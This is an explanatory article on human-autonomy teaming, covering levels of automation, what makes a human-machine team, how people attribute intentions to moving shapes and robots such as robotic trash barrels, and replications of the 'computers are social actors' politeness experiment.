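# Human-automation teaming and people's social responses to autonomous agents

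## Automation, autonomy and teamwork with machines

Human-autonomy teaming is a field of research and engineering concerned with people who work alongside machines that choose some of their own actions, such as drones, warehouse robots, self-driving cars and software agents. Psychologists, roboticists, computer scientists and specialists in human factors (the study of how people use equipment at work) contribute to it, and many of its early experiments simulated military missions. The field overlaps with research on people's social responses to machines, because someone who works with a machine that makes choices tends to form a view of what it is trying to do. That view affects how closely they watch the machine, how much work they hand over and whom they blame when something goes wrong.

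Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, introduce the subject with a thought experiment about a pilot. On an ordinary flight, the pilot sets heading and altitude on the autopilot much as a passenger picks a floor in a lift, and sees the device as part of the controls. The same pilot would probably recoil from flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted human wingman. The pilot's life depends on a sophisticated machine in both cases, but the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check. The pilot has to rely on the drone for a whole mission, through events that nobody can list beforehand, and may wonder whether it will help when needed and whether it registers the same threats. Lyons and colleagues think that the two cases involve separate modes of human behaviour, and that the wingman case draws on social habits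 that evolved in group foraging and warfare. The evolutionary claim is a hypothesis, but the contrast between the two cases is a useful introduction to the vocabulary.

### Automation and autonomy

Automation is technology, such as an autopilot, that carries out a defined task a person used to do, within limits that a designer or operator sets in advance. It can be quite flexible within those limits. Some systems take over part of a job when sensors detect that the operator is overloaded, but the designer has fixed both the trigger and the response in advance.

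Autonomy is a machine's capacity and permission to choose its own actions. An autonomous agent is a robot or software system that pursues a goal over several steps without a command for each step. Lyons and colleagues also associate autonomy with learning and with adapting to situations the designers did not foresee.

The distinction between automation and autonomy is not sharp. Both kinds of machine run on algorithms, so Lyons and colleagues place the distinction "in the eye of the human beholder". People do not need to think about a machine's goals if they can predict its behaviour exactly, but otherwise they need some understanding of its goals and capabilities. In one experiment that Lyons and colleagues cite, participants complied twice as often with a planner's proposal to re-route a drone when they could see the reasons for it.

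A machine's autonomy is also separate from how social it seems. People respond strongly to Paro, a companion robot in the form of a baby seal, as a social being, although it has almost no autonomy. A warehouse cart may choose its own goals, plan where to put stock and steer around staff without anyone feeling they have a relationship with it.

### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

The definition of autonomy above has two parts, capacity and permission, and a machine can have one without the other. Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), call them self-sufficiency (what a machine can do unaided) and self-directedness (what it may do free of outside control). NASA's early Mars rovers had more self-sufficiency than self-directedness. They could do a good deal by themselves, but a failure would have been so serious that NASA had a large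 team of engineers manage them closely. Self-sufficiency always depends on the task and setting. A household thermostat has plenty of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness when its job is to keep a house warm, but the same device would not be self-sufficient outdoors in an Antarctic winter.

Crossing the two dimensions gives four combinations, each with its own typical problem:

| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
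|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine acts freely in situations beyond its ability | Poor understanding: the machine is able and free to act, but people cannot follow what it is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people do most of the work | Under-reliance: rules or habits keep a capable machine from acting |

"Over-trust" here refers to a decision about permission. Strictly speaking, trust is an attitude, and people can give a job to a machine they do not trust much, for example because they are short of time.

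Designers usually try to move from the burden corner to the opposite one, raising ability and permission together. Bradshaw and colleagues warn that trouble continues even when the two are in balance, because a capable machine is hard to work with if it gives no sign of what it is doing or will do next. They call this "strong silent automation", a term borrowed from the engineer David Woods. Under-reliance is the right label only if the machine was competent enough for the situation, and the people who set the limits often cannot know that beforehand. NASA may well have been right to be cautious with a rover that nobody can repair.

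### Levels of automation

An older approach ranks automation on a single scale, from full human control of a task to full machine control. Each rank is called a level of automation. The best-known scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. No robot of the time could do such work alone, so the practical question was how much computer help to give the human operator. The ten steps below follow the later version in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000).

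| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
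| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Parasuraman and colleagues also split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can set a different level of automation for each stage, so a single number can't describe the whole system. A navigation app, for example, collects traffic reports and works out travel times with no human help, recommends a route (level 4 for the decision), and leaves all the steering to the driver.

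Driving has its own scale, which SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out for engineers and regulators:

- **Level 0, no driving automation.** The person does all of the sustained driving.
- **Level 1, driver assistance.** The system handles either steering or speed.
- **Level 2, partial driving automation.** The system handles both, while the driver watches the road.
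- **Level 3, conditional driving automation.** The system does all of the driving under set conditions, and a person must be ready to take over when it issues a request.
- **Level 4, high driving automation.** Within its set conditions the system needs no such person.
- **Level 5, full driving automation.** The system can drive wherever a human driver could.

An official chart, described in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, divides the six levels more simply into those that need human supervision and those that do not. The border between Levels 3 and 4 has caused confusion. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, the 2021 revision clarified it, including the role of the "fallback-ready user" who stands by to take over.

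A level on the driving scale applies to the feature in use, so one car can be at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later. The levels also assign roles rather than describe what people actually do. SAE International points out that a driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control is neglecting the role of driver but still holds it.

### Objections to a single scale

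The ranking is the weakest part of the ten-level scale. A thermostat switches the heating on without asking or telling anyone, which puts it near the top. The early rovers could do far more, but they would rank near the bottom because engineers managed them so closely. From level 5 upward, the levels differ only in who must approve an action and who is told about it, so they track self-directedness and almost entirely omit self-sufficiency. Bradshaw and colleagues similarly argue that the levels are not consistently ordinal, because it is often unclear which of two actions is "higher", and one machine can be low on one dimension of autonomy and high on the other.

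A panel of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a similar view in 2012. It had heard from several organisations that wanted to base development plans on levels of autonomy, and it recommended dropping the debate over definitions. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the panel thought readers of Sheridan's scale wrongly assumed that a vehicle operates at a single level and that higher levels are technically more difficult. A real mission consists of many functions, some running at the same time, and each can have its own division of work between person and computer.

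Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels treat very different kinds of work as equivalent, encourage people to see activity as a neat sequence, and leave out the ways one party can support another's work. Their complaint that the levels give designers too little guidance is fair, but it would apply to most classifications.

Researchers also disagree about how well models built on stages and levels predict what operators do, and how useful they are in design. The human factors researcher David Kaber questioned both. Jamieson and Skraaning largely agree with him. They accept that models based on human information processing may not describe operators in complex systems, and they want research to move from constrained, artificial situations to the problems of real workplaces. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defends the approach he helped create. He argues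 that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can meet some of Kaber's concerns about design. His argument leaves open whether laboratory findings carry over to a control room.

Levels of automation remain useful when applied to one function under stated conditions, because they give experimenters a variable to set. *Teammates Instead of Tools* describes a 2022 experiment in which each participant monitored four agents that detected objects on a mission, under four conditions. In the manual condition, the agents gave no help identifying targets (level 1). In the others, they suggested a target type (level 4), marked it subject to the person's confirmation (level 5), or marked it and let the person change it afterwards (level 7). The last condition was called "veto", although a veto before the machine acts is level 6 on the original scale, so the labels have drifted even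 among careful users.

*Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, a robot experiment from January 2026, compared manual control, shared control and full automation. Participants reported much less workload under full automation than under the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. Successive increases in automation can therefore have very different effects on workload.

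Levels also help to settle who is responsible for what, which is the main use of the driving scale. A system's level need not stay fixed. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines "flexible autonomy" as automation whose level can change over time and from one function to another. This answers part of the Defense Science Board's complaint.

### What makes a team

Definitions of a human team usually require at least two members who depend on each other and share a goal. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2020), in a review also titled *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, extend this to teams of one or more people and one or more autonomous agents, who depend on each other in both their activities and their outcomes and pursue a common goal. Each member has a distinct role, and the people recognise the agent as a member. The agent also needs some agency of its own, which the review sets at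 level 5 or above on the ten-step scale. It classes levels 2 to 4 as tools, levels 5 and 6 as partial autonomy, and level 7 and above as high autonomy.

A thermostat meets the criterion for level of agency but none of the other criteria for a teammate. Nobody gives it a role in a joint effort, and it does not adjust its work to what the household is doing. This is why O'Neill and colleagues treat agency as necessary but not sufficient for teamwork.

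A lane-keeping system nudges a drifting car back between the lines. SAE International leaves such systems off its scale of driving automation because their help is momentary and doesn't change the driver's role. A system that steers continuously would count as Level 1, but the driver would still be responsible for all of the driving and would only get help with part of it.

With the warehouse robot the answer depends on the layout of the work. If it only steers around people as it would around pillars, there is no interdependence and so no team. If a worker packs orders from the shelves that the robot brings, and the robot's next trip depends on the worker finishing, the two depend on each other, and they form a team provided that the worker thinks of the robot as holding a role. (O'Neill and colleagues left physical robots out of their literature search, but only because a physical presence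 may have psychological effects of its own.)

A present-day coding agent can take a bug report, search the code, edit several files, run the tests and submit the change for review. It is at level 5 if the developer must approve each command, and at level 7 if it finishes the job and then reports. The developer depends on the agent's changes, and the agent depends on the developer for the goal, missing context and review. Only the recognition condition is in doubt, because one developer may think of the agent as a junior colleague and another as an elaborate text editor. By this definition, the agent forms a team with the first developer but not with the second.

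O'Neill and colleagues justify this odd-sounding result with research on human groups, in which a real team has a boundary and its members know who is inside. But a developer who regards the agent as a text editor still has to coordinate with it, and can suffer just as much if it edits the wrong file. For safety and performance, interdependence and agency probably matter more than whether people recognize the agent as a teammate.

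Other researchers define teaming differently. The review *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* describes it as the closest form of interdependence combined with social bonding. Few warehouse robots would meet that definition. By contrast, McNeese argues in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* that an AI teammate need not resemble a human and should not be expected to interact like one. The looser definition is better for research because it lets researchers measure bonding instead of making it a requirement for teaming.

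### Where researchers have studied such teams

All 76 studies that O'Neill and colleagues found were simulations conducted outside real workplaces, and 57 of them involved military or emergency tasks.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies from 2015 to 2025. The largest group, 22%, dealt with workplace collaboration in general rather than a particular industry. Another 19% used games, because they are cheap to run and easy to control. Aviation, military and defence work accounted for 12%, emergency response for 11% and healthcare for 9%, so roughly a third of the studies concerned settings where mistakes can kill people. Performance was the main subject of 24 studies and trust of 15, while autonomy (how control is divided between person and machine) was the main subject of only eight and ethics of only five.

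These shares reflect how much attention researchers have given each domain and are a poor guide to the strength of the evidence, because Kargarnovin and colleagues did not formally grade the studies' quality. The shares also depend on the search terms. Transport and driving make up just 3%, probably because most of the large body of research on drivers and automated cars does not use the terms "human-AI teaming" or "human-AI collaboration". Software development is not among the domains, so the studies in this review offer little direct evidence about people who work with coding agents.

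## How people come to see intentions in machines

People usually say a machine is "trying" to do something after noticing a cue, such as the way it moves. They look for an explanation that would help predict what it will do next, and the easiest one is often a goal or a wish. Psychologists call this mental-state attribution. It is a form of anthropomorphism, the broader habit of attributing human characteristics to nonhuman things. A machine does not need a face or a voice to prompt such attributions. In the classic demonstration, people attributed mental states to pieces of cardboard.

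### Movement as a cue

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film about two and a half minutes long in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle, part of which opened and closed like a door. Heider and Simmel cut the shapes from cardboard and photographed them on a lit glass plate, moving them slightly between exposures.

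The first group, 34 women, watched the film twice and were asked only to write down what happened. One of them described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, but even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end. The other 33 wrote about living beings, nearly always people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In the usual version, a man is waiting for a woman, she arrives with another man, the two men fight, and the couple eventually escape.

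Heider and Simmel told a second group of 36 to treat the shapes as persons, so its answers are not evidence that people do this unprompted, but they do show how closely viewers agreed about the characters. All but one called the large triangle aggressive, mean or something similar, and 33 thought the disc went into the house out of fear or for protection. When a third group of 44 watched the film backwards, all but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. The shapes were the same, so the agreement in the second group probably came from the order and timing of the movements.

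The film was limited as evidence because Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements to look like a fight and a chase, and they had no comparison film of aimless movement. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a modern repeat with 32 new videos and 66 participants, reports that viewers again spontaneously interpreted the shapes' movements socially, though responses varied considerably between people and between videos. However, these videos also had social plots.

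In *Shared and Individual Tuning Curves for Social Perception*, Varrier, Su and colleagues (2026) used software to generate six-second animations of two discs moving on a white screen. One disc pursued the other but could stray by up to *s* degrees from the straight path to its target. Its "chase directness" was (180 − *s*)/180, so a disc that always headed straight for the other scored 1, and a disc that could stray by 90 degrees scored 0.5. Participants rated each animation on a scale from "moving independently" to "chasing". Their ratings rose with directness along an S-shaped curve, so a small change in the movement made the most difference in the ambiguous middle of the range. In a second task, the speed at which the discs charged at each other affected whether people saw playing or fighting.

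Each person also had their own curve, which was still recognizable when Varrier and colleagues retested them a month or two later. Some people see a chase where others see two discs wandering. Two people could probably watch the same delivery robot and sincerely disagree about whether it is following them.

Pursuit is only one of the cues. Varrier and colleagues cite earlier experiments that tested what makes a single shape look alive by varying its changes of speed and direction and whether it moved under its own power or according to the laws of mechanics. Another cue is how an object responds to others. Beier and Carey (2013) had infants of 12 to 13 months and adults watch a faceless object respond to an experimenter, whose actions differed between conditions. They checked whether the infants followed the direction in which the object seemed to be attending, and whether the adults later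 described it in psychological terms. A timely response was not enough by itself, since both groups treated the object as an agent only in some conditions, apparently those in which the exchange could pass for a social interaction.

### Why a goal can be the cheapest explanation

Heider and Simmel used words such as "fight" and "chase" in their own description of the film because, they explained, a purely geometrical account would have been too complicated to understand. The philosopher Daniel Dennett based a theory of prediction on much the same idea. He distinguished three strategies, or "stances". *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) explains them with his example of a person playing chess against a computer.

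Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what an object will do from its physical state and the laws of nature, as when a person expects a roof heavy with snow to collapse. This is hopeless against a chess computer, because nobody can keep track of so many physical variables. Someone who takes the design stance predicts from knowledge of how a thing is meant to work. A driver knows that the brake pedal will slow the car without knowing anything about the molecules in the brakes. A player who knew the chess program line by line could in principle work out its reply to any move, but Dennett thought the best programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player's best hope is then to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the computer will do what is rational given the rules and the aim of winning, and looking for that move.

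The intentional stance takes little effort because people can predict what a machine will do from its goal and situation, without understanding its mechanism. A warehouse worker who sees a robot carrying a shelf to the packing station can guess that it will go around a pallet in its way, without knowing which sensor detects the pallet or how the software plans a route. The same guess would work for a robot from a different manufacturer. However, the intentional stance assumes that the robot is competent. If the robot has a dirty sensor, or if the worker has guessed the wrong goal, the worker will make a confident but wrong prediction, and the design stance works better.

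People can take different stances toward the same machine. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, give the example of a phone. Its owner takes the design stance when they interpret a beep to mean that a message has arrived, but may switch to the intentional stance when the voice assistant gets a question wrong, and ask it why it is so stupid.

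### What makes people more likely to see a mind

Dennett's argument explains why seeing intentions can be useful, but not why some people do it more than others, or why people do it more with some machines. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) gave the best-known answer in *On seeing human*, where they proposed three factors. The first is how easily knowledge about people comes to mind and how well it seems to fit. People know far more about being human than about being a machine, so they use the human model by default, and a humanlike face or gesture brings it to mind more easily. The second factor is the motivation to explain and understand what something does. *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, a later chapter by Waytz, traces this to a general desire to deal effectively with one's surroundings by controlling, predicting and understanding them. The third is the desire for company, which should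 make lonely people more likely to see a machine as a companion.

If the second factor is right, a device that behaves unpredictably should seem to have more of a mind, because people have a greater need to explain it. *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism* (Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez, 2020) cites earlier experiments that support this, in which people anthropomorphized malfunctioning agents more. But a malfunctioning device can still be predictable. A torch with a flat battery fails every time, so it probably wouldn't seem to have more of a mind. The theory applies to faults that make a device's behavior hard to predict.

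Evidence from differences between people is weaker. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave 353 French speakers personality questionnaires and a test of how readily they explain a robot's behaviour in mental terms. People with a greater need for predictability did choose mental explanations more often, but the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.20 on the two parts of the test, so this need accounts for at most 4% of the variation. People who enjoy effortful thinking also chose mental explanations slightly more often, although Spatola and colleagues had expected them to work out the more accurate mechanical explanation. Perhaps these people found it more interesting to think about what the robot might intend.

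For the third factor, Varrier and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people with a stronger desire for social connection more readily detected intentions and interactions in animated shapes, while people who scored higher on autism-like traits detected them less readily.

"Seeing a mind" also involves at least two judgements. In 2007 the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner distinguished two dimensions of perceived mind. Agency is the capacity to plan, remember and control oneself, and experience is the capacity to feel things like hunger, fear and pain. Dennett's chess player has to credit the computer with agency but not with experience. Someone who apologizes to a vacuum cleaner after kicking it seems to credit it with experience but not agency. The distinction matters in practice because perceived agency affects whether people see an act as intended, and hence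 whom they blame for it.

### The barrel that wanted trash

Two field studies of robotic trash barrels show all of this outside the laboratory. Yang, Mok and colleagues ran the first in two dining areas at Stanford University, over eight two-hour sessions around lunchtime. Their robot was an ordinary grey barrel on the wheeled base of a robot vacuum cleaner. It could drive, turn, wiggle from side to side and jerk back and forth. It approached 155 individuals or groups.

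Many people behaved as if the robotic trash barrel wanted trash, though nobody had told them it was hungry. Adults spoke of "feeding" it. One man whistled and waved chopstick wrappers as he might for a dog, and when the barrel wiggled after he dropped them in, he told his colleagues that it was wagging its tail. A five-year-old boy went back to it four times, each time holding trash in front of its cameras and slowly pulling it away to make the barrel follow. Some people gave up sandwich wrappers they were still using to catch crumbs. Yang and colleagues observe that some people expected the barrel to thank them, whereas people expect to thank a waiter who clears their table.

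Hunger belongs more to experience than to agency, so these people attributed more to the barrel than they needed to predict what it would do. To throw away a wrapper, they only needed to think that the barrel was going from table to table.

The barrel's cues also mattered. In one session it turned to face each occupied table and wiggled, and 21 of 22 parties interacted with it. In another it stopped alongside without turning and didn't respond to calls, and 14 of 20 parties interacted with it. Yang and colleagues ran these sessions on different occasions and changed several things at once, so the difference can't be attributed to the wiggle alone.

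People also had views about whether the robot was autonomous or controlled by a person. Yang and colleagues found 28 comments on this in their interviews from the first site. Sixteen participants thought the robot was autonomous, and they generally described it as clumsy or unresponsive. One onlooker was sure it was autonomous because it was "too erratic to be controlled by a person". The other 12 thought somebody was steering it, and pointed to how neatly it moved between the tables or avoided the stairs. When the barrel bumped into things but also seemed socially aware, some people concluded that a human operator was crashing it on purpose as a joke. *Adventures of an Adolescent Trash Barrel* (2015), a short account of the roving barrel, also reports that people attributed social mishaps to greater autonomy.

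This result doesn't fit well with the simple claim that unpredictable machines seem to have more mind. The people who called the barrel autonomous meant that no human was driving it, and some of them said that it looked "programmed", which is an explanation from the design stance. Others reacted to the same bumping by comparing the barrel to a puppy or a toddler. In the session in which the operator made the barrel struggle on purpose, 10 of 18 parties reported a positive interaction, and eight of those 10 helped it, mostly by moving chairs. Seven parties in that session had trash. The five that thought the barrel was autonomous gave it their trash, while the two that suspected a human operator kept theirs because they took the collisions for malice. Seven parties are far too few to support a conclusion, but the pattern makes sense, because a clumsy machine is easier to forgive than a person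 pretending to be clumsy.

Yang and colleagues had an operator control the barrel the whole time. They used the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which a hidden person controls a machine that participants take to be autonomous. The operator at the first site was out of sight and relied on cameras in the barrel. The method lets researchers test behaviour that no software can yet produce, improvise when something unexpected happens, and learn how people respond before anyone has spent years on the engineering. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a truly autonomous barrel might give different cues, and that people might therefore respond to it differently.

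The study also can't show how much purpose people would have seen in a barrel that no one was controlling. Diners imagined the barrel's hunger, but a diner who thought it had come over on purpose to collect a wrapper was at least partly right, because a human operator had decided to send it there and its movement expressed that purpose.

For *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces*, Bu, Fischer and Ju (2025) put two remotely controlled barrels, one for landfill and one for recycling, in Astor Place, a busy plaza in Manhattan, over two weeks in the autumn of 2022. They identified 274 interactions in the footage and interviewed 65 individuals or groups. People asked the barrels whether they could throw something in, and took a wobble as a "yes" even when bumpy ground had caused it. A technical problem caused a delay after one girl dropped in her trash, and she took the delay as a "no". When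 the operators used one barrel to bump the other free after it got stuck, a passer-by asked whether the barrels were fighting. Nobody had intended those wobbles or the delay as signals, so their meaning came entirely from the observers.

Movement also became a cue for one interviewee, who first thought the breeze was moving a trash barrel, then realized that it was moving by itself and concluded that it was a robot. How people responded depended on the purpose they attributed to the barrels. A man who thought they were making their own rounds stayed on his phone until one came past, then tossed his trash in. Another person, who thought the barrels were demanding a response from people, waved trash at one to get its attention.

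Most of the interview responses were about whether moving trash cans were a good idea, whether they would make New Yorkers lazy or put people out of work, and who had put them there, rather than about what the robot wanted. Some people wondered if it was an art project, an experiment or a joke. Fourteen raised privacy concerns about the cameras. One man went around asking who was responsible and then pulled a barrel over. Bu and colleagues argue that people usually work out why a robot is there before they interpret its behaviour, because they use the answer to decide how to treat it. The intentions that matter to a passer-by may therefore be those of the company or city behind the machine.

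The sample's bias probably favors the robots, since those who agreed to an interview usually liked the idea and people who disliked the barrels tended to leave or refuse. Most participants in New York were also meeting such a robot for the first time. Neither study can show whether people would still see a barrel as hungry after a month.

### How often people choose a mental explanation

Marchesi and colleagues tried to measure how often people explain a robot's behaviour by mental states, using a questionnaire about iCub, a humanoid robot. Each of the 34 items has three photographs of iCub doing something, such as grasping an object or looking at a person, and two sentences that explain the behaviour. One sentence refers to a mental state such as curiosity or desire, and the other to a mechanism such as calibration. Respondents move a slider towards the sentence they find more plausible,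 from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

The average among 106 Italian speakers was 40.73, a modest lean towards mechanism. Marchesi and colleagues emphasize that this differs significantly from 0, but that shows little, because the slider does not go below 0 and a few answers favoring the mental explanation would be enough to produce the difference. The spread is more informative, with average scores for single scenarios running from about 10 to 78. People also tended to commit to one explanation or the other instead of staying near the middle. Of the 89 respondents unfamiliar with robots, 62 averaged below 50 and 27 above it.

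Marchesi and colleagues' results suggest that it mattered whether a scenario showed the robot alone or with a person, although they concluded that it did not. A person appears in eight of the nine scenarios with averages above 50, but in only 13 of all 34 scenarios. Spatola and colleagues later reduced the questionnaire to its 12 most consistent items, which fell into two groups, scenes with a person (averaging 50.78) and scenes with the robot alone (averaging 30.62). The scenes also differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled test of a person's presence as a cue, but it agrees with what Beier and Carey found about social interaction.

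In a 2017 study, Thellman and colleagues showed 90 university students eight kitchen scenes in which either a person or a humanoid robot, both called Ellis, did things such as mopping the floor or burning a cake. The students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was and how plausible they found seven kinds of explanation for it. The ratings for robot and human were very similar, though the students differed in how far they accepted goals and lasting character traits as explanations.

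The two findings can be reconciled, because the share of people who "see intentions" in a robot depends a good deal on the answers the researcher offers. Thellman and colleagues took their explanations from a model of how people explain human behaviour, so the students could not choose a mechanical explanation such as calibration. Some of the descriptions also implied a mental state, such as "Ellis lies about having cooked the dinner", and a lie is hard to rate as unintentional whether a person or a robot tells it. When a mechanical explanation is available, as in the iCub questionnaire, many people choose it.

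### Talking about intentions and believing in them

A person who says that a robotic trash barrel wants trash may mean it literally, may be playing along, or may be using shorthand for "it approaches people who hold out trash". Thellman and colleagues compare this to watching a cartoon. Viewers who don't believe Donald Duck exists still understand that he is angry with the chipmunks who are stealing his pancakes. Likewise, a chess player who takes Dennett's intentional stance can predict a computer's moves from its "wish" to win without having any opinion on whether it has wishes.

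Questionnaires about plausible explanations do not distinguish between these possibilities, and researchers lack a standard instrument that would. Galvez and Hanono (2024) looked for valid and reliable questionnaires on the attribution of minds to humanoid robots. They reviewed 501 papers but could include only 11, and the instruments in those papers usually measure mental-state attribution as one component of something else.

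Brain imaging lets researchers study how people respond to machines without relying on self-report. Wykowska (2020), in *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*, describes an experiment in which people interacted with a human, a robot and a computer program while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Areas associated with mentalizing, or keeping track of what others think and want, became active only with the human partner. This is evidence against the idea that people treat a robot as a mind in the full sense, but it is not conclusive, because mentalizing may depend on the task. Thellman and colleagues object that one set of experiments with a negative result of this kind used only rock-paper-scissors, a game that gives players little to understand about an opponent.

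Other measures have given different results. Wykowska also reviews experiments on gaze cueing, the tendency to look where someone else is looking. When a face on a computer screen glances to one side, people detect a target faster if it appears on that side. In one such experiment, the effect was larger for human faces than for robot faces, but it depended mainly on whether participants believed that a person or a program controlled the eyes. The same robot face could therefore affect attention more or less depending on that belief. This is evidence that such beliefs influence more than what people say about robots, and it fits the New Yorkers' interest in who was running the barrels. However, brain systems that respond to other people's actions often respond to a robot's actions too. Wykowska concludes that the findings on mental states are mixed.

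The largest survey of this research, *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022), supports a similar view. It reviewed 155 empirical studies and found that people consistently attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. Socially interactive behaviour appears to change the size of these differences. The tendency also depends on the person's age and motivation and on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. However, studies that asked people what they thought produced results that conflict with those from studies that measured behaviour or brain activity. The most plausible reading is that people easily and often adopt the intentional stance towards machines, but that fully believing a machine has a mind is separate and probably rarer. The stance may matter more for someone who works next to a robot, because it shapes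 what they expect the robot to do.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from silent shapes and from robots that move or pose without speaking, whereas many autonomous agents now have no body and communicate in fluent sentences. People in Astor Place asked the barrels questions, waited for answers and thanked them, although the barrels had shown no ability to converse, which hints at how strong a cue language could be. People are similarly polite to many other machines. On the three-factor account, fluent language should have a larger effect than a wiggle, because until recently people had conversed only with other people, so knowledge about people should come to mind at once. An observer has to infer that a barrel wants something, but a text-based agent can write "I want to check this first", leaving its user to decide whether the sentence reports a goal, describes the next step of a program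 or merely imitates the way people write.

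## When people treat machines as social partners

The New Yorkers who thanked a robotic trash barrel were following a rule of manners that people normally reserve for each other. In the 1990s the Stanford researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued that people automatically apply social rules to almost any interactive machine, usually without noticing and even while knowing that it is a machine. Their thesis is known as "computers are social actors" (CASA). CASA is a claim about behaviour, so it goes further than the intentional stance, which people can take towards a machine without feeling any need to be polite to it.

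*The Media Equation* (Reeves and Nass, 1996) states the thesis in its strongest form: "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." Reeves and Nass reasoned that for nearly all of human history anything that acted socially was a person, so the brain never developed a way to tell real partners from simulated ones. People can override the response by thinking about it, but this takes effort, and they tend not to when they are tired or busy. They expected age and experience with computers to make no difference.

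Reeves and Nass tested whether people treat computers as social partners by taking a published finding about how people treat each other, replacing "person" with "computer" and running the study again. By 1996 they could count 35 studies of responses to media, on subjects ranging from flattery to personality.

### The politeness experiment

A person who asks "How did I do?" usually gets a kinder answer than a third party who asks about them. Nass et al. (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people extend the same kindness to a computer. The participants were Stanford undergraduates with plenty of computer experience, and each went through four steps:

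1. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date, and the participant marked how much they already knew about each. Participants believed that their answers determined which facts came next, but everyone saw the same 20.
2. The computer gave a 12-question multiple-choice test.
3. It told every participant that they had got eight answers right. After each question it also displayed praise for its own teaching, so that nobody could be in doubt about which opinion would be polite.
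4. The participant rated the sessions on adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". One group did this on the same computer, another on an identical second computer, and a third on paper.

The experimenters had removed most other social cues. The screen showed only text, with no face or name, and the computer referred to itself as "this computer", never as "I".

People who answered on the same computer rated it more highly than the other two groups did, and their ratings varied less from person to person. Nass et al. had predicted both results, because polite answers resemble each other more than honest ones do. A second experiment, with 30 new participants and computers that spoke, gave the same pattern.

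Afterwards the participants said confidently that they would never change an answer to be polite to a computer. Reeves and Nass took this as evidence that the politeness was unconscious, although people who had not been polite would have said the same. They had a stronger reply to the objection that participants were really being polite to the programmer. Those who used two computers assumed that one person had programmed both, so politeness to the programmer would have affected their answers on the second machine too.

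The study's weak point was its size, with only ten people in each group. When a study that small finds a significant difference, it often overestimates the size of that difference.

### A repeat with 132 people

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, ran the experiment again at a Dutch university in 2022. She followed the original scripts but dropped the paper questionnaire. The difference disappeared:

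| | Original study | 2022 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| People in the two computer groups | 20 | 132 |
| Average rating on the same computer | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| Average rating on the other computer | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Spread of ratings on the same computer | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Spread of ratings on the other computer | 2.5 | 2.1 |

With 132 participants, the replication was very unlikely to miss a difference as large as the original one. The data are still consistent with a small difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations.

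Heyselaar mentions several limits. She could not get the original model of computer, and she tested only politeness, which is one of many social rules. Participants may also have assumed that the two machines shared data over a network, and so might have been polite on both. This would fit the results fairly well, since both groups in 2022 resemble the polite group of the 1990s in average and spread, and the ratings on the second computer changed most. But the results would look much the same if the Dutch students simply liked the tutoring more, and comparing averages across thirty years and two countries is risky. The paper questionnaire would have helped here, since few people think a computer can access what they write on paper. Heyselaar left it out because people may answer differently on paper for unrelated reasons.

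Tests with newer devices have not reproduced the original result. In a smartphone study with 108 participants, Carolus and colleagues found practically no difference between ratings given on the phone people had just used and ratings given on another phone. People were more critical when they answered on their own phone, perhaps because they felt closer to it and so answered more honestly.

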